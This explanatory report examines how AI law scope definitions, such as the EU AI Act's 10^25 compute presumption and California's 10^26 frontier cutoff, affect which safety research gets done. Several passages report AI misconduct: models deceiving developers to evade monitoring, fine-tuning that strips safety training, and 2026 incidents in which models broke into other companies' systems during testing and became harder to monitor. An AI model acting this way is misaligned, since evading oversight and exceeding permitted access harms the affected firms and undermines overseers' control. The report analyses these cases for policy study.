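# How legal definitions of AI systems affect which safety research gets done

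## How can a legal definition change what researchers study?

Each law on advanced artificial intelligence has a scope definition, which sets out the systems, companies or activities its duties apply to. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties for model developers on those with "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable of the models that can do many kinds of task. A Californian law of September 2025 applies to "frontier models". Only developers in these categories have to assess their models for certain dangers and report on this. Safety research, meaning work to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, happens largely in and around the same companies, so these definitions might also affect where research money, staff and attention go, though that needs to be tested against evidence.

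Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released to the public in July 2024, falls inside the European category but outside the Californian one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The State of California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. In Europe, Meta must therefore evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it adequately secure, although it has until August 2027 to comply because the model was on the market before the duties began. In California, the model triggers no duties, although the law encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models of this size.

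### Counting the operations

Both cutoffs refer to training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and here it is a count, not a speed. Developers usually estimate the figure. For a standard language model the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more.

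Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

which matches the team's own figure. At the same model size, Meta would have crossed the European line after about 4 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 41 trillion.

"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters on any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the usual practice of counting only these active parameters in the formula, so a very large model of this type can have a modest compute total. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. In one of the European Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations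 a second and 50% use come to about 10^23 operations. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% either way, which would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold.

European developers must count the computing power used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data toward a model's total, since both add to the model's abilities. They may leave out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A laboratory can therefore do any amount of this safety testing without pushing the model over the cutoff.

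### Five kinds of criterion

Besides inputs such as compute, legislators can define a category by capability, developer size, use or harm. The legal basis of the EU category is "high-impact capabilities", which the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, quotes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, and the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". California uses developer size when it reserves its fullest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU also regulates by use. It prohibits certain kinds of social scoring and systems that manipulate people, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These prohibitions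 apply regardless of the underlying model's size. California's reporting duty depends on harm, and applies, for example, when a developer loses control of a frontier model and someone dies or is injured.

These criteria differ in when a developer can know whether the definition applies. A developer knows its compute and revenue, at least approximately, before training starts. It doesn't yet know the model's capability, and someone has to test the model to classify it, so a capability criterion by itself creates demand for evaluation research. Use depends on what customers do, and harm becomes apparent last.

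Early certainty about whether a definition applies appeals to companies and makes a category easier to plan around. California's legislature has told the state's Department of Technology to consider it when recommending changes to the definitions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, advised against using compute alone. It was even less favorable to generic measures of company size, because small firms can build influential and risky models, and it cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The report considered thresholds based on test results and observed impact promising but hard to put into practice. The law that followed uses compute to define the model and revenue to identify the larger developers.

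### From the definition to the laboratory

Sociologists call systematically neglected research "undone science". Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, use the term for areas of research that go unfunded, unfinished or ignored even though social movements or civil society groups think they are worth studying.

One case described by Frickel and colleagues concerns Louisiana's air standards, which set limits for toxic chemicals as averages over eight hours or a year. People living beside refineries and chemical plants suspected that short bursts of pollution were making them ill, and used cheap sampling "buckets" to collect air over a few minutes. Officials replied that such samples could not be compared with the standard. In the town of Norco, where residents had found very high concentrations, Shell Chemical began an extensive monitoring programme in 2002, but it was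 designed around long-term averages and did not show the effects of the bursts. The rules also helped the residents, because using the official laboratory method allowed a federal laboratory to check the quality of their data. The case shows a legal definition both hindering and helping research, but the evidence comes from interviews and fieldwork, and Frickel and colleagues leave open how far it generalises.

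Something similar could happen with AI through six routes. The most direct is a duty to test. Providers of systemic-risk models in the EU must run evaluations, and large frontier developers in California must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A company with such a duty needs people who can assess the risks that the law names.

Public money is a second way legal definitions can affect research, because governments use the terms of their own laws when they commission studies and buy products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret one commitment in the code, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Nobody would have asked that question without the code. However, the study is a legal analysis with a checklist, so it is not evidence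 that experimental work has shifted. Procurement could affect more research if governments bought only from suppliers that met particular standards or passed particular audits.

Definitions also affect who gets access to models and data. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission would gain the power to demand access to frontier models that August, and that its evaluation unit had 36 people. This power can open up models that outsiders could not otherwise study, though a unit of that size will not study many of them. Under California's law, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can give outside testers early access without triggering the publication duties that come with a release.

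Some benchmarks and standards also borrow legal terms, and with them the law's boundaries. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers voluntary guidance for developers and evaluators. Its "frontier model" category roughly matches the EU's systemic-risk category and one in Executive Order 14110, an American order on AI safety, and it leaves small, narrow-purpose systems out of scope. The order ceased to be in force in January 2025, the month the profile was published, so a legal term can stay in use among researchers after the law behind it has gone. The profile also departs from the AI Act by including models that developers use for research before putting them on the market, which the Act excludes.

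A developer may also try to stay out of the category. In their summary of workshops on how to define "frontier AI", held before legislators adopted either law, Toner and Fist predicted that strict duties tied to compute would encourage creative accounting. They based this prediction on American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into smaller ones. The equivalent in AI would be research into getting more capability from less of the compute that counts towards the threshold, and the resulting models would escape the duty to test.

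The last route is disclosure, where a rule meant to bring problems to light can discourage developers from looking for them. A frontier developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. Developers tend to learn of deaths and injuries without searching, but they may not notice a model deceiving them to get around monitoring, which can also be a reportable incident. California has reduced the disincentive in several ways: deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and large developers must in any case publish how they assess catastrophic risk. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must report incidents but need not publish an assessment framework, so they still have an incentive not to look.

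### Who does the research

Legal definitions put the most pressure on company safety teams, because their employers must test systems and follow disclosure rules, and may choose to keep systems out of the legal category. Standards also specify which tests are acceptable.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, depend on public money and on access. If an institute has regulatory powers, the definition can also limit its remit. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that Congress normally uses a statutory definition to set the scope of an agency's authority, and that changing an agency's own, more detailed definition can take from six months to over four years. An institute working under an old definition may have little authority over a new kind of system, even if its scientists think the system is dangerous.

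Contractors are the outside firms and non-profits that test models for developers or governments. The duty to test affects them indirectly, through demand for their services. Procurement, access and standards also affect them. The European Commission describes this group as "still developing", expects its methods to be inconsistent at first and may set a common approach. If it does, the wording of the Act will influence their methods more than it does now.

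Legal definitions affect academics least directly. Few academics train models anywhere near the cutoffs, and the European exclusion for research models covers much of what they do train. The definitions still influence their work indirectly, through grant terms, the models they can access, and the benchmarks on which their colleagues expect results. Academics are also freer than the other groups to ignore a legal category.

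### What would count as evidence

The fact that a legal definition can change what researchers study does not show that one has. Good evidence would include a change in what researchers study after the law took effect, a comparison group that the law did not affect, and some way to rule out the possibility that the law copied research already under way.

There is no single date at which to look for a jump in research, because the AI Act takes effect in stages and companies can prepare in advance. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, fines became possible in August 2026, and models like Llama 3.1 405B have until August 2027 to comply. These laws also compel developers to publish, so a rise in published evaluations could mean that companies are testing more or only that they are releasing results they used to keep private.

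A comparison group is harder to find than the opening example suggests. Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations are a poor basis for comparing Europe with California, even though only the European duties apply to them. A company that offers the same model in both places has no reason to test it twice, and it can use what it learns from European testing in California. Models just below a cutoff are also a poor control group, because developers may have kept some of them there because of the law.

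There is a serious possibility that developers' existing practices shaped the law instead. In Senate Bill 53, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the kind of safety framework that the law now requires. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors to the workshops that Toner and Fist summarised, and Barrett and colleagues based their guidance partly on what DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face were already doing. We would therefore expect the risks named in a statute to closely match the tests that laboratories run, whichever came first. Better evidence that the law changed research would be a kind of test that no laboratory ran before the law named it, and that developers covered by the law then adopted while similar developers outside it did not.

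## How did the EU decide which AI models count as general-purpose or systemic?

For more than two and a half years, EU institutions disagreed about whether a law on AI should cover models or only the products that companies build with them. Under a law that covers only products, a company selling a hiring tool must test the tool, but the laboratory that trained the model inside it doesn't have to test anything. If the law also covers models, the laboratory must test too, including for dangers that no single product would reveal.

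### From intended uses to general-purpose systems

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal treated AI much as EU law treats products such as toys and lifts, so the rules for a system depended on the "intended purpose" its provider gave it. An annex listed high-risk areas such as hiring, education, policing and border control, and anyone selling a system for these purposes would have to test it first. The Commission hoped that a law based on uses would still work as the technology changed. However, a language model that can write poems and also screen job applications has no single intended purpose, and the proposal had no category for it, even though OpenAI had released one such model, GPT-3, the year before.

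National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were the first to address the question. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed the term "general purpose AI systems" for systems with widely applicable functions such as translation, image recognition and question answering. Slovenia introduced the category to exempt it. A company would not come under the law just by selling such a system, but a customer who gave the system a high-risk purpose would take on the law's duties.

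France took over the Council presidency in 2022 and reversed the approach. Under the position governments agreed in December 2022, the high-risk requirements would apply to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. Providers could still avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith.

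Slovenia's version had the advantage of putting responsibility on whoever chose the use and could see its dangers. But a small firm that buys access to a large model cannot inspect the training data or do much about how the model behaves. American developers generally preferred to leave the duties with their customers. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

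### "Foundation models" and the revolt against them

OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before EU governments settled their position, and the European Parliament wrote its own version with ChatGPT in mind. In June 2023, Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

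Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. It refers to models trained on broad data, generally by "self-supervision at scale", that others can adapt to many tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, so nobody has to label the examples. The Stanford group wanted a name that conveyed that many later systems would be built on one unfinished model and inherit its faults. This suited the Parliament's argument that the law should deal with problems where they start.

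The Parliament's draft had the widest testing duty of all the drafts. It would have required every provider of a foundation model, whatever its size, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to involve independent experts in the evaluation.

The draft affected research within days. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), graded ten providers against twelve requirements from the Parliament's text. Only one, the open project behind the model BLOOM, scored at least 75%, and three scored below 25%. The researchers took their question from a legal definition that never became law. However, they graded only what companies had disclosed and ran no new safety tests on the models.

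In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risk lay in applications and not in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no sanctions at first. France and Germany had national companies to protect. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were trying to catch up with American laboratories, and both lobbied against the Parliament's approach.

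In December 2023, negotiators agreed to replace "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and split the category in two. All providers would have to document their models and respect copyright, but only those whose models posed "systemic risk" would have to evaluate them for large-scale dangers. The Parliament kept binding duties for the largest developers, while the three governments secured a role for codes of practice and a much narrower group of developers subject to those duties.

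The cutoff of 10^25 operations put very few models in the upper group. The Commission said at the time that it captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, but named no European model. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Mistral Large 2, a French model released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put it above the cutoff.

### What the final definitions require

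Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems. It also mentions training by "self-supervision at scale", a phrase from the Stanford group's definition of "foundation model", although the final Act doesn't use that term.

Systemic risk depends on two further definitions. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with those "recorded" in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve and depends on someone having measured their capabilities. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks that are "specific to" these capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights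 or society. A strict reading excludes harms that small models cause as readily as large ones, however common those harms are.

One of the two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk category under Article 51 is by having high-impact capabilities, which the EU presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will exceed the threshold.

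A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on promised safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. This procedure could matter more as the most advanced models improve. The amount of compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is fixed, but newer models have far surpassed it in capability, so Meta could now make a much stronger case for removing it from the category than in 2024.

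The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation exists because, as the Commission acknowledges, some models below the cutoff may also pose systemic risks. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the numbers of business and individual users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

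The Commission can also change the cutoff, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act. A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so the Commission can update the number without repeating the full legislative process.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, describes two exclusions for research, development and prototyping before a model goes on the market. Article 3(63) leaves out models used for this work, and Article 2(8) puts the work itself outside the Act. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. A safety researcher who trains a model to deceive people, in order to study deception, therefore has no duties under the Act while the model stays in the laboratory. But uploading a model to a public repository,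 even for free, can count as placing it on the market if the upload is part of a commercial activity.

### The 2025 guidelines

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, and by 2025 many developers still could not tell whether they were covered. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

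The consultation draft that spring had suggested a cutoff of 10^22 operations, according to a comparison in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Act's preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general, and the cutoffs in both versions were attempts to turn this into a single figure. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion.

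The European Commission raised the cutoff tenfold after deciding that several of the reference models behind the lower figure were "unrepresentative" of what the Act should cover. Academic groups and non-profits had trained these models only for research, and the Commission removed them from its examples. Many academic models now fall outside the category even if their makers release them. The higher cutoff still covers many models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that scale and another 126 that might reach it.

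Models that do only a narrow task don't count as general-purpose, even if they exceed the compute threshold of 10^23 operations. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech, and similar examples for upscaling images, playing chess and modelling the weather. An unusually versatile model can still count as general-purpose below the threshold. In both cases the Commission considers how many things a model does well, not how dangerous any of them might be.

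The guidelines also had to decide what happens when one company modifies another's model. The modifier becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose a company continues to train Llama 3.1 405B. A third of 3.8 × 10^25 is about 1.27 × 10^25, and with 405 billion parameters the company would reach that after

D ≈ (1.27 × 10^25) / (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 5.2 × 10^12

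or 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. The company would then have to notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic-risk models, including evaluation. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of medical text, by contrast, takes about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.2% of the amount that triggers the rule. If the company neither knew the original compute nor could estimate it, the Commission would substitute a third of 10^25, which the company would reach after about 1.4 trillion tokens.

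The Commission chose a relative threshold so that modifiers of small and large models would face the same test, and it concedes that few modifications currently meet it. It assumes that this much extra training changes a model's risks in ways the original developer could not foresee. Much smaller changes can also have this effect. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. Somebody who did the same to an open model would use far less than a third of the model's original training compute, and so would have no duty to test the result. The original developer might study such tampering as part of its own risk assessment, but the rule gives the person who modifies the model no reason to study it.

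### Is compute the right measure?

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to decide which AI models count as general-purpose or systemic. In their study for the Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) concluded that compute is still the best proxy available before deployment for what a model can do. Outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and using more of it costs more, so a cutoff mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

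They were more doubtful that a fixed number would work for long. Better algorithms keep getting more ability from the same compute, so the level of capability that a cutoff corresponds to keeps rising. Developers have also moved much of the work out of the initial training run. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a count of training operations does not include that compute. Frequent updates and synthetic data from other models make it harder to say where one model's training ends and another's begins.

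Erben and colleagues recommended using the cutoff to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and reviewing it regularly so that it continues to do so. By that standard, 10^25 was already too low when the study appeared, because Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. If the cutoff were raised, developers of older and weaker models would no longer have to evaluate them. Regulators could then examine the remaining models more closely, but fewer models would undergo mandatory tests.

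The study is limited as evidence because few companies publish how they divide their compute, and its advice rests partly on informal conversations with their employees. Its recommendations are not the Commission's position, although the Commission drew on the same group of experts for its guidelines. The study and the guidelines both favour notification before the main training run, and both start from a broad count of compute and then list exceptions.

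The Commission appears to share the concern. Its overview page for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the 10^25 cutoff as "currently under review". As far as the public record shows, the Commission had changed neither the cutoff nor the July 2025 guidelines by early December 2026.

### Enforcement, and models that escape from tests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information and access to models, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says that it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and will use formal powers when these are not enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office made its first formal requests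 for information, the mildest of these powers, on 24 August, and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

The hardest problem of the first months concerned the research exclusion. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts OpenAI's own finding that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role". In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported similar incidents. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews,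 2026), amid doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also found lawyers disputing how far the Act reaches.

A developer could argue that the exclusion in Article 3(63) means a model still in testing is not yet a "general-purpose AI model", and that Article 2(8) exempts the testing itself. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a break-in hardly fits that definition.

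Experimental and in-house models may still fall under the Act. The Commission counts everything from the start of the main training run as one model's lifecycle, and expects developers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks throughout. An experimental version of a model already on sale could then fall under the duties for that model. Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Companies may use a model purely internally without taking on duties, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future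 ones may not be.

The argument for coverage seems weakest for a model that a company trains only as an experiment, never sells and doesn't use to run its products. Such a model could be more capable than anything on the market, and its developer would have no clear duty under EU law to evaluate it.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Monitoring is a current problem in safety research, and the two companies are among the best placed to work on it, but a request for information does not oblige either of them to run a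 new experiment.

### Who had to test under each draft

The effect of the changing definitions is easiest to see by applying each draft to the same three companies. One trains a very large general model, one trains a small general model, and one builds a hiring tool on either model.

| Text | Very large model | Small model | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No duty to test unless sold for a high-risk use | The same | Must test |
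| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Expressly exempt | Expressly exempt | Must test |
| Council, December 2022 | Adapted high-risk requirements, unless the provider rules out high-risk uses | The same | Must test |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Must test, with independent experts | The same | Must test |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Model card under a code of conduct | The same | Must test |
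| Final Act, 2024 | Must evaluate for systemic risks | Must document the model, including any test results, with some relief for open-source releases | Must test |

Small developers gained most from the final compromise. The Parliament's version would have required them to evaluate their models with outside help, whereas the Act mainly requires paperwork from them. The largest developers lost the exemption that Slovenia had offered, but some of them already did part of what the Act requires. OpenAI, for instance, had brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The final definition may therefore have changed research more by sparing dozens of smaller companies, which were less used to testing, than by requiring tests from companies like OpenAI.

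Every version of the Act required the maker of the hiring tool to test it. Its duties now apply later than the others because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For now, the EU can enforce only one of these testing duties, the one on the largest models. The 2021 proposal did not contain that duty, and three governments tried to remove it.

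## Which models do the American compute cutoffs catch, and which do they miss?

The main American cutoff is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Researchers suggested the figure in 2023 as an example in an appendix, and an executive order and the laws of three states later adopted it. California legislators removed most of the provisions that would have let the definition adapt as the technology changed. By the end of 2026, at least one leading laboratory was releasing models that were among the most capable available but fell below the cutoff.

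### An example in an appendix

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues brought the term "frontier model" into policy in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping people design biological weapons. They argued that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, that misuse is hard to prevent after release, and that copies spread quickly. They concluded that governments should set safety standards and require developers to report what they are building.

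The definition needed a proxy that developers could apply before training. The appendix suggested simply treating any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, used about 2 × 10^25. The example threshold was about five times that, so a law that used it would at first cover no models.

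Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. It defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. American law used the number from the appendix instead of this definition or the one based on danger.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the danger it posed. The model had to be broadly trained, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Until the Commerce Department worked out technical conditions, however, companies had to report only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower cutoff for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Their reports to the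 government had to cover training plans, security and red-team test results.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first publicly released model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out the following month. Companies may have filed reports on models still in training, but no public model's testing can be traced to the order.

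### What California took out

Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models likely to do as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024. A developer that used better algorithms to get the same performance from a tenth of the compute would still have been covered. Critics objected that a small company could not be sure whether the second clause applied to it. Wiener removed the clause in June, and the bill then covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

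At the time, the two conditions picked out much the same models. Nvidia's H100, then the standard training chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. The chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations are

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 × 10^7

or about 70 million, which at $2 an hour cost roughly $140 million. But computing gets cheaper. Once the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, the cost test would have released models that the compute test still caught.

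Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Somewhat surprisingly, the law he signed a year later, Senate Bill 53, uses the same compute cutoff.

SB 53 also became narrower before it passed. Under the July 2025 draft, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations would have owed duties for all its foundation models, including smaller ones. The final law covers only models above that threshold. It also added the $500 million revenue test for the fullest duties. The draft would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer from 2027. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass.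 The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's cutoff through secondary legislation.

The final law counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the result is not a frontier model. If the developer later improves it with a further 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model.

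A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not have these duties, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. SB 1047 was stricter on this point and would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million test of computing costs. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) for more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 aligned the main thresholds with California's, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois adopted the 10^26 threshold in Senate Bill 315. A shared threshold lets companies sort their models the same way in each state, but a model that California's law misses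 will probably fall outside New York's and Illinois's too.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute cutoffs in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argued that compute is the most suitable measure for a first look at a model because developers can estimate it early, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it correlates with what a model can do. Erben and colleagues made the same argument a year later.

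The correlation is their main evidence, and it comes from "scaling laws", regularities in how models improve with size and data. In the fit that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, the avoidable part of a model's error in predicting text shrinks roughly as

C^(−0.15)

when the developer balances model size and data well. Ten times as much compute multiplies this error by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.7, a cut of 30%. Researchers have found such curves to hold over many orders of magnitude. But the curve is smooth and describes text prediction. It has no step at 10^26, and it can't tell a legislator how much compute a model needs before it can help somebody build a weapon.

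Heim and Koessler wanted the cutoff only to trigger notification and closer study, with the results of that study deciding which precautions a developer must take. If a cutoff is used this way, catching harmless models is acceptable, because the tests that follow will show that they are harmless. But a dangerous model below the cutoff doesn't trigger those tests, so the error goes uncorrected. The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below its cutoff. SB 53 has no such procedure, so California can't correct a miss unless the legislature changes the law.

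Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, thinks such misses will be common. She had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, but in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written while she was at Cohere, she called the cutoffs shortsighted and likely to fail. Her main evidence is that small recent models often beat large older ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released the year before and has more than twenty times as many parameters. She attributed such gains to better data, training after the main run, and methods that use more compute when the model answers a question.

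The gap between the two models is smaller in training compute, the unit that the laws use. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on only 3.5 trillion, so by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D they took about 7 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. Both were far below any American cutoff, and beating an old model on general benchmarks doesn't make a new one dangerous. Still, a fivefold reduction in under a year in the compute needed to reach the same performance is a serious problem for a fixed cutoff.

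Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured this drift more systematically in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued after the executive order, the compute needed t months later to match a 10^26 model of October 2023 would be

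C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

By December 2026, 37 months later, this comes to about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the European cutoff. With a halving time of 14 months, it would be about 1.6 × 10^25. These figures are rough because the calculation extrapolates a trend in text prediction well past its data. But over the whole range, the result is less than a fifth of the American cutoff.

One could reply that the law should keep up with the most capable models, and that older frontier models need less attention as society adapts to them. Heim and Koessler say that regulators should update the thresholds. The reply is a good one if each year's most capable models keep using more compute. A fixed threshold would then catch more and more models, and the worry would be that it catches too many.

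### How many models were supposed to cross the line

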